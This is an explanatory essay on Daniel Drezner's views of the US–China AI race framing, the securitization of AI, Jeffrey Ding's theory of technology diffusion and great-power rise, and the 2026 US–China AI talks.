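# Daniel Drezner on US–China competition over AI and the arms race framing

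## Drezner and the claim that the United States and China are in an AI race

Daniel W. Drezner is an American political scientist and the Academic Dean and Distinguished Professor of International Politics at the Fletcher School, Tufts University's school of international affairs. His faculty page, The Fletcher School's *Daniel Drezner*, lists his fields as economic statecraft (the use of trade, finance and sanctions for political ends), American grand strategy, global political economy and power in world politics. He earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1996, taught at the University of Chicago and the University of Colorado at Boulder, and has held positions at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and at the US Treasury. His seven books include *All Politics Is Global* and *Theories of International Politics and Zombies*. He also writes for scholarly journals, the magazine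 *Foreign Affairs* and, several times a week, his own newsletter, *Drezner's World*.

AI takes up a small part of this output. Five texts bear on it:

- a 2019 journal article on technology and international relations;
- *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"* (2023), a newsletter post about a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen;
- *How Everything Became National Security and National Security Became Everything* (2024), a *Foreign Affairs* essay in which AI is one item on a long list;
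- a four-page review of a book by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, which Drezner contributed to a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025);
- *Three Readings About Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post from autumn 2025.

Only *Three Readings* is entirely about AI, and much of it quotes other people. None of twelve posts from late November and December 2025 in the archive of *Drezner's World* has AI in its title. Readers have to piece together Drezner's view of the AI race from works on other subjects. But he takes the technology seriously. In *Three Readings* he wrote that the national economy best placed to develop and exploit AI "might be poised for hegemonic leadership".

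### What the terms mean

In an arms race, two rivals each add military capability in response to the other. The race need not have an end, and it can leave both sides poorer and no safer. The AI race framing instead holds that the United States and China are competing for a decisive lead in AI, which one of them will win. *The Myth of the AI Race*, a critical essay in Foreign Affairs, describes the framing as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". People who hold this view freely mix the two ideas. In a July 2025 article on the Trump administration's AI policy, The Hill quoted officials who compared AI to the space race, which had the Moon as its finish line, and a commentator from the investment firm Wedbush Securities who spoke of "an AI arms race".

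Both draw on the idea of a new Cold War, in which US–China rivalry repeats the US–Soviet contest, with two blocs and a struggle across every field. The comparison predates the current excitement about AI. During Donald Trump's first term, Ryan Hass and Zach Balin of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, observed that Americans were invoking the Cold War almost daily to describe the rivalry with China, and that talk of an "arms race" was also frequent.

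In Drezner's discipline, a power transition occurs when a rising state overtakes the leading one, and a hegemon is a state strong enough to set and uphold the main rules of world politics. In his *Asia Policy* review, Drezner called the 21st century "a boom time for power transition theorists". Since the 2008 financial crisis they have argued, without much agreement, over whether and when China will overtake the United States in relative economic power. He thought part of the confusion was that nobody is sure which economic sector will settle the matter. Those who see an AI race believe that the sector is AI and that the country that leads in it will be the hegemon.

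### Who holds the race view

Drezner's review names two people who hold this view, Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt. Allison is a Harvard political scientist who had already described China as a rising power on course to collide with the United States, the ruling power. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google who at the time chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to plan for American leadership in the field. In August 2020 they published the Belfer Center paper *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, which they said was meant to sound an alarm. They wrote that China was already a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in commercial and military uses of AI, and that this was a race that "the United States can and must win".

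Allison and Schmidt based their case on many kinds of indicators. Tencent's payment service had 900 million Chinese users, while Apple Pay had 22 million American users. In 2018 China filed two and a half times as many AI patents as the United States and received half of that year's venture capital investment in AI. It also graduated 185,000 computer scientists a year, compared with 65,000 in the United States. Allison and Schmidt conceded that patents vary in quality, and their forecast depended on the kind of progress that came next. They expected a decade of applying known methods to favour China, because it had more data, and a decade of breakthroughs to favour the United States, because it could recruit from the whole world. They thought it most likely that the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years and that China would then quickly overtake it.

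Five years later, the race view was official policy. On 23 July 2025, the Trump administration released its AI plan, *Winning the Race* (White House, 2025). It opens with a quotation in which the president calls it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, summed up the plan's subject as American supremacy in the race with China. The plan's central claim, which The Hill quoted from the introduction, is that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap "broad economic and military benefits".

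The plan has three parts, according to the White House's page *America's AI Action Plan*. First, the government is to remove regulation that slows AI companies. Second, it is to speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power supply, since China has been expanding its electricity grid while American capacity stagnated. Third, it is to sell American AI to allies and tighten export controls, the limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to rivals. The plan also addresses adoption. In a section that AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces in full, the White House identifies slow uptake in large, established organisations as the bottleneck. The plan has aims besides speed, and it also funds work on evaluating AI systems and understanding how they reach their outputs.

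The historian Niall Ferguson, of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, describes the race in the darkest terms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper dated 2 June, Ferguson (2026) finds "two barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of American companies and one between the two superpowers. Money and physical supply limit them, but he argues that regulation in the United States hardly does. He readily uses the phrase "new Cold War". Allison and Schmidt predicted that China would overtake the United States, but on his account this has not happened at the frontier. He finds that China lags in advanced chips and in the performance of its best models, though it leads in electricity generation and in how fast it can build data centres. Ferguson disagrees with the administration about what to do, but he treats the race as a fact.

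### The argument in steps

These writers stress different things, and none of them sets the reasoning out as a formal argument. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. AI adds to a country's military and economic power.
2. An early lead in AI may compound, above all if AI speeds up AI research.
3. A rival's lead could therefore become irreversible.
4. So restraint is dangerous.

The claim about power is empirical, and much of the evidence for it is already available. Allison and Schmidt's military argument begins with speed. A fighter pilot observes, orients himself, decides and acts, and the pilot who completes that cycle faster than his opponent wins. AI can run the cycle many times faster than a person, so the pilots of an air force that declines to use it will lose. A subtler advantage, they add, is that the leader in a technology finds out first which existing weapons it has made useless.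 British admirals learned what submarines could do when one German U-boat sank three armoured cruisers in a single morning in 1914, after Britain had already spent its money on a battle fleet.

Ferguson cites newer cases. The Pentagon reported striking more than 2,000 targets in Iran in four days with help from an AI system that finds and selects targets, although he thinks press accounts overstated the AI's contribution. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and other critical infrastructure. In the short run, such a tool favours attackers because they need only one flaw, while defenders must find and repair them all.

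Drezner accepts much of the economic half of the claim, which is less contentious. Andreessen had written that economic, cultural and military strength all come from technological strength, and that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. In his 2023 post, Drezner considered these ideas true and very old.

A lead in AI compounds if the leader's models do more of the work of building the next models than the follower's weaker models do. The leader then improves faster, and a one-year gap widens with each generation instead of staying at a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in an essay that 404 Media quoted. If China cannot get millions of chips, he wrote, only the United States and its allies will have the most capable models, at least for a while; and because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed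 into a durable advantage". David Feith, writing in 2026 for the Hudson Institute, a conservative research institute in Washington, reaches a similar conclusion. He expects computing power to be the decisive factor, since it lets a country train larger models and run more experiments. Six years earlier, Allison and Schmidt also saw a race, but held that in AI "brain power matters more than computing power".

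A lead could also reinforce itself through the market. The White House was making this point when it wrote about the largest ecosystem. If most of the world builds on American chips and models, American standards become the default, and newcomers have to fit in with them. Allison and Schmidt made the same argument about operating systems and social networks.

Whether leads in AI compound is also an empirical question, and supporters of the race view know that their case depends on a forecast of how fast a leader pulls away and how fast others catch up by copying. According to Ferguson, Anthropic expected others to match Mythos within six to eighteen months. In its May 2026 paper, the company called on Washington to tighten export controls and to stop Chinese firms from "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. It estimated that stricter limits on Chinese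 access to computing power would leave America with about eleven times as much as China's AI sector, enough to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic also described two versions of 2028, one with democracies far ahead and one with the Chinese Communist Party competitive near the frontier, and warned that the chance to secure the first might not last long.

The claim that a lead in AI could be irreversible is much more ambitious, and the evidence for it is thinner. Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, said that the first nation to harness AI would have "a decisive advantage on the battlefield for many, many years". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in an interview that Ferguson cites, saying that if America does not win in AI, "then it's game over". Amodei was more careful and wrote of a possibility. Events could confirm or refute these claims, but nobody can test them in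 advance, so all three men argue from precedent. Ferguson's precedent is the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

The nuclear comparison also gives the best reason to think that an AI lead might keep its value. Once each superpower could answer any nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own, extra warheads added little, and the contest reached a plateau. Allison and Schmidt looked for a similar plateau in AI and could not identify one. They also argued that it matters greatly who wins, because AI strengthens central authority and so offers the Chinese Communist Party a way to make one-party rule durable at home and attractive to other governments. This argument is partly a prediction and partly a judgement about which political system ought to prevail.

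The conclusion about restraint is a practical judgement that measurement alone could not establish. It requires weighing the harm of losing against the harm of going too fast, and believing that the rival would not slow down too. American policy since early 2025 has strongly favoured speed. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) recounts, Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. Three months later the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule on the export of AI technology two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled American innovation. In May 2026 Trump put off an order on voluntary government review of new models because, Ferguson reports him saying, America was leading China and he wanted nothing to get in the way. The version he signed on 2 June asks some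 companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

Believers in the race do not all draw this conclusion. Amodei and Anthropic want export controls to restrain China, while Ferguson wants restraint from both countries. He reasons that if Chinese leaders also believe an American lead could become permanent, they have a motive to act before it does, most obviously by taking control of the waters around Taiwan, the island where the company TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. He therefore proposes an arms control agreement covering AI and a joint US–Chinese regime to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading. Despite their alarm, Allison and Schmidt had asked in 2020 whether the two countries should explore something similar. Their model was President Truman's 1945 request that his secretary of war, Henry Stimson, think seriously about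 sharing the atomic monopoly with the Soviet Union, an effort that failed.

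## Drezner's objection to treating everything, AI included, as national security

When American officials call something a matter of national security, it gets higher priority for attention and money. Drezner's 2024 essay is about how many subjects have gained priority this way, including AI, climate change, ransomware, protective equipment and critical minerals. He wrote that AI may well pose critical threats in the years to come, but he objects that officials keep adding to the list of national security concerns and hardly ever take anything off.

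### How a threat gets on the list and stays there

Drezner thinks national security should, in theory, be easy to define. For the United States, it covers any rising power or malevolent transnational threat that directly challenges the country's sovereignty or survival. This definition is broad enough that he includes climate change, because it endangers the economies of cities such as Miami and New York. China's military use of AI and a terrorist's use of it would presumably count too, but AI in general would not.

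American governments have never kept to one definition of national security for long. George Washington and Alexander Hamilton used the phrase without explaining it, as did Congress in the National Security Act of 1947, which created the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Security Council. The range of issues it covered narrowed a little when tensions with Moscow eased in the late 1960s and widened again after the oil embargo of 1973. Drezner reviewed the National Security Strategy, a report on threats that presidents send to Congress, and found that the range grew steadily after 1990, despite the Soviet collapse. The 2022 edition, for example, includes a promise to work on food systems "from cultivation to consumption".

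The Pentagon has far more money than the State Department, and Congress funds security more readily than diplomacy. People with a cause to promote, whom Drezner calls policy entrepreneurs, therefore present it as a national security problem. Scholars of international relations call this securitization. It can do good, as when American officials argued around 2000 that HIV/AIDS might topple African governments. Drezner suspects they exaggerated, but the argument helped secure funding for a treatment programme that has saved millions of lives.

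Removing a threat from the list is much harder than adding one. Voters are more likely to hold it against a president if he plays down a danger that then arrives than if he gives a warning that comes to nothing. For example, the first Trump administration disbanded the National Security Council's global health directorate in 2018, before Covid-19. Agencies also defend existing priorities, because their budgets depend on them and their staff have spent years becoming experts in them. Pessimism about American power makes this worse, since officials who expect decline see a tipping point in every issue. Drezner found one clear exception in Russia, which dropped out of the strategy documents after the Cold War but later returned.

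Drezner compares the expanding definition of national security to a ratchet and warns that "if everything is defined as national security, nothing is a national security priority." In his view, officials spread money and attention too thinly and may miss a real danger. He points out that the attacks of 11 September 2001, the pandemic and the Hamas attack of October 2023 all surprised a government that had a long list of threats.

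This last step is weaker than the others. The surprises show that a long list does not protect a country, but not that a short one would, and Drezner's own example from 1950 suggests it might not. Secretary of State Dean Acheson left Korea outside the American "defense perimeter" that January, and within six months North Korea invaded the South and drew the United States into a war.

Drezner treats the worry about AI as the latest in a series. Since the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, he wrote, American policymakers have panicked about losing their technological edge, first to Moscow, then to Japan and now to China. Recently they worried about semiconductors, and he predicted that they would "obsess" about AI for at least the rest of the decade.

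### Sorting the list

Since threats so rarely leave the national security list, Drezner would have officials rank them. They could sort threats by urgency. He counts terrorism and Russian aggression as immediate, AI and China's rise as medium-term, and climate change as a problem whose worst effects come later. Officials could also say whether each threat calls for proactive measures, defensive ones or both. An annual scorecard would let an administration lower a threat's ranking without having to declare it over.

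In a response, Think Global Health, a website on health policy, questioned whether ranking threats is practical, since it requires some agreement about what is dangerous and a polarised country has little. China is a partial exception because the parties largely agree about it. Officials could therefore easily agree to put AI near the top of a scorecard for its link to China, whatever they thought of the technology's own dangers. The website also noted that decades of calling pandemics a security threat had not prepared the United States for Covid-19, so a high rank does not guarantee good policy.

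In *Where Trump's National Security Strategy is Right*, published on 13 December 2025, Drezner (2025) agreed with the Trump administration's criticism that earlier National Security Strategies were laundry lists. In its own new strategy, the administration prioritises dominance in the Western hemisphere, limits on migration, shifting burdens to allies and economic security. Drezner vehemently disagreed with these priorities but granted that the administration had made choices, so a determined administration can override the ratchet.

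### Drezner on Cold War thinking about China

Neither the 2024 essay nor the 2025 post mentions an AI arms race by name. Drezner's views on Cold War thinking are clearer in *There is no China crisis* (2020), an essay about China as a whole for the libertarian magazine Reason. In it, he described an American habit of "freaking out about powerful rival nations". Americans panicked over fast Soviet growth and Sputnik, and later over Japan's rise, when members of Congress smashed a Toshiba boombox on the Capitol grounds. Both rivals then stagnated as their populations aged. He expected China to follow, because its growth rate had more than halved in a decade and its median age was about to pass America's.

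He also thought that Washington's new consensus on China increasingly sounded like containment, with authoritarian capitalism in place of Soviet communism. He wrote that Cold War hawks had exaggerated Soviet capabilities and that China hawks were repeating the mistake. In the essay's one line on AI, he wrote that China still lagged in AI research by its own rankings. Three months later, Allison and Schmidt called China a full-spectrum peer.

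Two earlier false alarms do not prove that the third is false. The Scholar's Stage's *It Is Time For a Libertarian Case Against China* dismissed Drezner's essay as an apologia for Washington's old China policy, whose flaws had been plain long before China began detaining Uyghurs en masse. But Drezner had conceded that trade had not made China freer, that some Chinese conduct truly challenged American security, and that it made sense to prohibit predatory Chinese practices in "winner-take-all sectors". The last concession matters here because people who believe in an AI race think AI is such a sector.

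Applying these essays to an AI arms race is therefore an inference. Drezner's argument gives reasons to expect that Americans will overstate the threat and that some of them will profit from doing so, but determining whether they have overstated it requires evidence about AI.

### Does the race label fit?

An arms race ought to show up in military budgets. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind its first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI made up roughly 1% of the US defence budget. He preferred the term "adoption competition". He thought getting a technology first mattered less than working out how to use it, as armies once had to do with the tank.

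The budget has been growing, though. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The two sources' figures must cover different spending, since 1% of the American defence budget would be more than $8 billion. Neither figure covers China, the other participant in the supposed arms race. Military budgets also leave out the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are putting into data centres, whose products the armed forces can buy.

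Scharre fears a different kind of arms race, one in speed. If one side gains an advantage by letting machines decide when to fire, the other will feel pressure to do the same, even if both would rather keep people in charge. He compares the danger to the "flash crashes" that trading algorithms cause in stock markets, except that war has no equivalent of an exchange that can halt trading. Such a race could happen on a small budget, though he expects the change to take decades.

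Transformer's account of lobbying could illustrate how Drezner's policy entrepreneurs gain from the national security label. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work, and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. The day after Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told the president in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI War". Scale had won a Pentagon deal worth $249 million in 2022.

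AI companies also used the national security label in a way that Drezner's essay does not cover. They often wanted to avoid government restrictions, rather than get government money like the policy entrepreneurs he describes. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. In its comments on Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the race as a reason to loosen copyright rules on training data.

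The companies also disagree about what winning requires. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. If the race can justify both policies, invoking it doesn't help anyone choose between them. Drezner makes the same complaint, more broadly, about the national security label. The companies could still be right about China, and Transformer accepts that some of them sincerely believe in the threat. It also discloses that its own main funder supported some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy.

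The claim that the race has one finish line is harder to assess. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, rejected it in Foreign Affairs in January 2026, arguing that neither country can achieve true dominance in AI. The two governments seem to want different things. China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through industry to support growth and cope with an ageing population. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing "along other axes of progress", which Transformer lists as efficiency, adoption and physical integration. They do so partly out of necessity, because Chinese companies have less capital and fewer advanced chips. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI.

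Americans have not agreed on what winning the AI race would mean either. Members of the Biden administration worried that whoever reached AGI first would stay dominant permanently. David Sacks, who became Trump's AI adviser, said that winning means the world runs on American technology instead of China's.

He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, reviewed the academic and policy literature and traced the framing largely to securitization, in which officials and commentators see civilian AI as a military asset too and so treat it as decisive for national security. Critics in the literature reply that this exaggerates China's abilities, feeds a military build-up that then seems to justify itself, and ignores every country except the US and China. He and Heeks explain well why the narrative spread, but a survey of arguments cannot establish whether it is true.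 If a lead in AI does compound without limit, the race can be won whether or not Beijing is trying to win it.

### A threat that deserves the label

The best counterargument to Drezner is that AI can break into computers. Scharre expected AI to spread fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare, which already runs at machine speed and has none of the logistics that slow armies. Six months later, after Anthropic's Mythos had proved good at hacking, Chris McGuire, a former Biden official at the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote that the consequences of losing the AI arms race were "no longer theoretical". He called AI models the decisive tools of attack and defence in cyberspace and wanted the United States to extend its lead.

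Drezner classed AI as a medium-term concern in 2024, but by 2026 one part of it, AI hacking, had become urgent. An official who followed his scheme would move AI hacking to the top of the list and leave AI's slower economic effects where they were. Officials can't make that distinction if they rank all of AI as a single threat.

Even a genuine national security threat need not call for an arms race. Wright (2026), in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, compared AI hacking to a pandemic, which harms rivals alike. A terrorist group might get hold of a self-spreading hacking system, or one government might mistake a computer failure for an attack and retaliate. Like Ferguson, he also warned that a growing American lead, which he put at about seven months, could tempt China to strike first. Richard Nixon faced a similar problem with missile defence and signed a treaty limiting it,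 because each side was safer if the other could still retaliate. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the *China Talk* podcast, thinks hopes for cooperation are naive because no dialogue will stop states from wanting to hack each other. He is probably right about espionage, but both governments have something to lose from the accidents and terrorism Wright describes.

### The talks of September and November 2026

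Trump and Xi Jinping planned to meet in Washington on 24 September, and commentators disagreed about the prospects for cooperation on AI. Palmer (2026), in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety*, expected little cooperation because the two leaders had fundamentally different ideas about the technology and how to regulate it. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, thought the two countries could cooperate without trust or consensus. He considered a sweeping treaty too ambitious but doing nothing even worse, since a model that helps terrorists is dangerous wherever its developers work.

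The September summit went somewhat better than Palmer had expected. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) that the United States had announced regular talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump described agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should stay under human control.

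Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). *A Summit That Distracted from Global Conflict’s Future* (2026), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, called the Shenzhen summit "ridiculous" and predicted unrelenting competition and proxy wars.

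So far the talks have produced a dialogue, an incident channel and some spoken assurances, none of which limits what either country may build. These results are closer to Singer's modest cooperation than to a bargain, and they do not show that the rivalry is fading. Bessent, who announced the most ambitious of the assurances, had earlier said that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Drezner pointed out in 2020 that the United States worked with the Soviet Union on arms control and space research during the Cold War.

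## Which country gains from AI: Drezner's exchange with Jeffrey Ding

Drezner's fullest discussion of AI and Chinese power is his review of *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), in which Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University argues that a country can gain the most from a technology even if another country invents it first. Drezner and colleagues debated the argument in *Asia Policy* in October 2025, and Ding answered them in the same issue. If Ding is right, much of what Washington and Beijing are competing over will not decide which becomes richer and stronger.

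### Why the inventor may not win

A leading sector is a new, fast-growing industry, such as textiles in the First Industrial Revolution. Most scholars of power transitions have assumed that the country that controls such an industry becomes the top economic power. Ding looks instead at general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, work well with other inventions, and have so many uses that they change most sectors of an economy. Electricity is the standard example. His theory centers on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors to ordinary users across the economy. In *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025), a podcast from the Washington research institute CSIS, he said that many people wrongly assume the next breakthrough decides who leads.

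AI can be described as a leading sector, made up of the companies that build models, or as a general-purpose technology that spreads as organizations such as banks and hospitals use those models. Two analysts can therefore agree on how many AI patents China files but disagree on whether the number matters.

Ding's evidence is mostly historical. He argues that Britain did well in the First Industrial Revolution because it had a large class of mechanical and civil engineers. Trade associations connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, mechanics' institutes taught the skills in night lectures, and mechanised production spread across many industries. The United States overtook Britain in the late 19th century, even though Germany had the star chemists and the dominant chemical industry. American manufacturers had adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts almost everywhere, and they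 used basic chemical processes in many industries.

Japan is the hardest case for the older view. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, but Japan did not overtake the United States, as that view implies it should have. Computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, and the United States had the productivity boom of the 1990s. In Japan, computers changed services too little to raise productivity much. Ding also compared a larger group of countries statistically, relating training in software engineering to the spread of computers.

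In a hypothetical example, a technology raises productivity by 10% in every sector that adopts it. Country A invents it, but the sectors that adopt it produce only 30% of A's output, so A's productivity rises by 3%. Country B copies it, and the sectors that adopt it there produce 70% of output, so B's productivity rises by 7%, more than A's, even though A invented the technology.

The example assumes that B's copy is as good as the original. If A kept to itself a better version that raised productivity by 25%, adoption across 30% of its output would yield a 7.5% gain, and A would gain more than B. People who expect the leader in AI to steadily widen its lead assume a difference in quality of this kind.

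Ding applied the theory to AI in a chapter on the United States and China. China scores well on research spending, scientific publications and patents, but he found that it trailed the United States in software engineering skills, in the use of new technology by businesses and in how well its economy absorbed information technology generally. Disagreeing with Allison and Schmidt, he concluded that the United States was better placed to train the people who would spread AI. He calls the means of training them "skill infrastructure", and he told the Asia Experts Forum in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* that it should include community colleges and certificate programmes. Drezner wrote that Ding's prediction about the United States and China was enough by itself to make the book a notable contribution on great-power rivalry.

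### Drezner's objections and Ding's replies

Drezner was persuaded by Ding's argument that scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors, and he thought the statistical and historical evidence supported it. But he called the book's answer unsatisfying, mainly because he doubted that anyone could use it.

Nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Drezner wrote that without some way to identify them early, the contrast between general-purpose technologies and leading sectors is "a distinction without a difference". If green technology ends up more widely used than AI, for example, spreading it will probably require different institutions, and a government that had trained AI engineers would have prepared for the wrong technology.

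Ding replied that forecasts need not be perfect to be useful. The economist Sergio Petralia has measured how general a technology is by counting the technical classes that contain patents using its vocabulary. The European Commission also keeps a list of "key enabling technologies". Patents show only that inventors have found many uses for a technology, not that its users have become more productive, so Petralia's method answers about half of the objection. Drezner hardly needed the rest answered in the case of AI, since he noted in *Three Readings About Artificial Intelligence*, a newsletter post written soon after the roundtable appeared, that strategists widely regard AI as the most significant general-purpose technology in decades.

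Drezner was more troubled by the delay of many years that Ding described between the arrival of a general-purpose technology and the rise in productivity. He did not dispute the history. The economist Zvi Griliches, who studied hybrid corn, had found that a single sector can take a generation to make full use of a new technology. Robert Solow joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came only in the following decade. But if the delay is that long, a power transition begins decades before anyone can see it, and even far-sighted politicians have no reason to plan for it. Worse, a country could follow an excellent grand strategy and still lose its position because a rival spread a technology faster.

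Ding cited the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chipmaking, as an example of politicians doing what Drezner thought they could not. The law also pays for technical training, which will help diffusion if Washington carries it out in full. Ding added that scholars can tell governments what to avoid. He wrote that American policymakers were fixated on stopping advanced inventions from leaking to China, and that they could at least stop shutting out Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

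This is Ding's most useful reply, because a government can avoid harming itself without looking decades ahead. Then, a little impatiently, he quoted a line Don Draper shouts in *Mad Men*, "That's what the money is for!", and said that his job was to find out how technology changes the balance of power, while policymakers had their own. That is partly fair, because Drezner's objection about the delay concerns what officials can do with the theory, and a theory can be true even if officials find it hard to use.

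Rivalry might give politicians the incentive that Drezner could not find. Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad argued in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to adopt policies that speed up the use of new technology, because they fear becoming vulnerable. Most states rely on technology from abroad, so how intensively they use it explains much of the difference in their economic development. China's AI+ Initiative, with its emphasis on spreading AI through industry, fits their argument. If Milner and Solstad are right, talk of an AI race could do some good by pushing governments towards diffusion, although it has more often pushed Washington towards guarding inventions.

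### The missing politics

Drezner's last complaint was that the book is "devoid of politics" because nobody in it faces a trade-off or loses. In *Technological change and international relations*, Drezner (2019) had argued that new technology in general makes some people worse off. Even a productivity boom does this, and the losers may try to stop it. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, gave the current example of the Trump administration and Congress working to block renewable energy, which might be a general-purpose technology.

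Ding conceded that the question needed more work and suggested where to start. A policy that favours one industry has a few big winners who will lobby hard for it, while training engineers for the whole economy helps many people a little, few of whom will lobby for it. The lobbying over AI in Washington fits this pattern well, since AI companies have asked for looser rules and public money for their own industry. Ding also suggested that decentralised systems of science and education might respond faster when employers need new skills.

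Drezner had made a similar argument 24 years earlier. In *State structure, technological leadership and the maintenance of hegemony* (2001), he argued that centralised states are bad at fostering innovation, especially when they are already technological leaders. Their governments are more likely to make mistakes, and no region or city can reverse those mistakes. Taylor (2007) explains in *Political decentralization and technological innovation* that people whose skills or capital are threatened by a new technology will try to obstruct it. In a centralised state, they have to win over only a few officials to get a policy that applies to the whole country. In a decentralised state, a province can set different policies and serve as a test bed for new ones. Drezner thought decentralisation was necessary for staying at the technological frontier but not sufficient, since size, resources and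 luck also mattered.

The 2001 article includes what Drezner later found missing from Ding's book. It identifies people who lose from new technology, a way for them to resist it and a reason why some countries resist less. Drezner tested his argument on two rivalries, Britain against Germany in the late 19th century and Japan against the United States in the late 20th. In both, the more centralised country (Britain, then Japan) faltered after early success. Taylor objected that two cases are too few. He added that France, Sweden, Israel and Finland innovate at or near the frontier with centralised governments, while decentralised Australia, Austria and India do not. He then compared countries by patents, scientific publications and high-technology exports and found almost no sign that decentralised states do better. He thought international pressure might matter more, which is close to Milner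 and Solstad's view.

Taylor's results undermine the 2001 theory but do not quite settle Ding's suggestion that decentralised countries may be better at spreading skills, because patents and publications measure invention. Drezner's own cases have the same limitation. He treats Germany as the success in his first pair because it caught up with Britain at the technological frontier, but in Ding's account of the same decades, Germany had brilliant chemists and still failed to take the lead in productivity. It is also unclear how to classify China, whose ruling party is highly centralised but leaves provinces and cities to run much of their own industrial policy.

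Drezner's 2001 article warned that policymakers prefer a strong central state because it makes policy easier to carry out. A government that believes it is racing for survival in AI has even more reason to centralise. If he was right, centralising would weaken the system that gave the country its lead.

### Does China's size change the answer?

David Kang, a specialist in East Asian international relations at the University of Southern California, thought Ding had overlooked a simpler reason why Japan never caught up, which was that it had too few people. Kang put Japan's population at about a third of America's, so each Japanese would have had to produce three times as much as each American to match the US economy. China has four times America's population, so it needs to reach only a quarter of American output per person.

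Kang also cited a figure from Ding's book. Between 1978 and 2007, 78% of China's growth came from gains in total factor productivity, which means more output from the same labour and capital. Sceptics had long said that East Asian economies grew only by adding more of both. If China's growth came from efficiency, Kang reasoned, the country may have more room to innovate than the sceptics thought.

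Ding answered that Japan's population was about half of America's and that its challenge had been real. In the early 1990s Japan's GDP per person peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total GDP reached 71%. China's total is now about 65%, and it is further behind in efficiency. Ding thinks national power depends on both size and efficiency, because a state with a huge population has to spend heavily on welfare and domestic security before it can project power abroad. He cited the political scientist Michael Beckley, whose measure multiplies GDP by GDP per person. China has four times America's population, so its GDP per person is about 16% of the American level and its score is roughly a tenth. Even if the two economies were equal in size, which is Kang's threshold, China would score only a quarter of the American level.

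Ding's figures for Japan can't both use the same prices. A country with half of America's population and 85% of its GDP per person would have an economy about 43% as large, not 71%. Market exchange rates made Japan look bigger in the early 1990s, when the yen was strong, and they make China look smaller. After adjusting for local prices, China's economy is already larger than America's. Kang therefore has the stronger case that China's size lets it challenge the United States in a way that Japan could not. But this doesn't refute the theory of diffusion. China still has to raise its output per person, and Ding claims that spreading AI widely would do more to raise it than inventing the best model. Kang wasn't sure whether his points counted for the theory or against it.

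### A possible bubble and a route to hegemony

In *Three Readings*, Drezner raised a more immediate concern, that companies were borrowing more and more to pay for the AI boom. He quoted the economist Brad DeLong, who thought the American economy would probably be in recession if not for optimism about AI. He also quoted Gillian Tett of the *Financial Times*, who reported that ten loss-making AI start-ups were together worth close to $1 trillion and that AI suppliers such as Nvidia were helping to finance their own customers. The interlocking deals reminded her of the links between banks and insurers before the 2008 crash.

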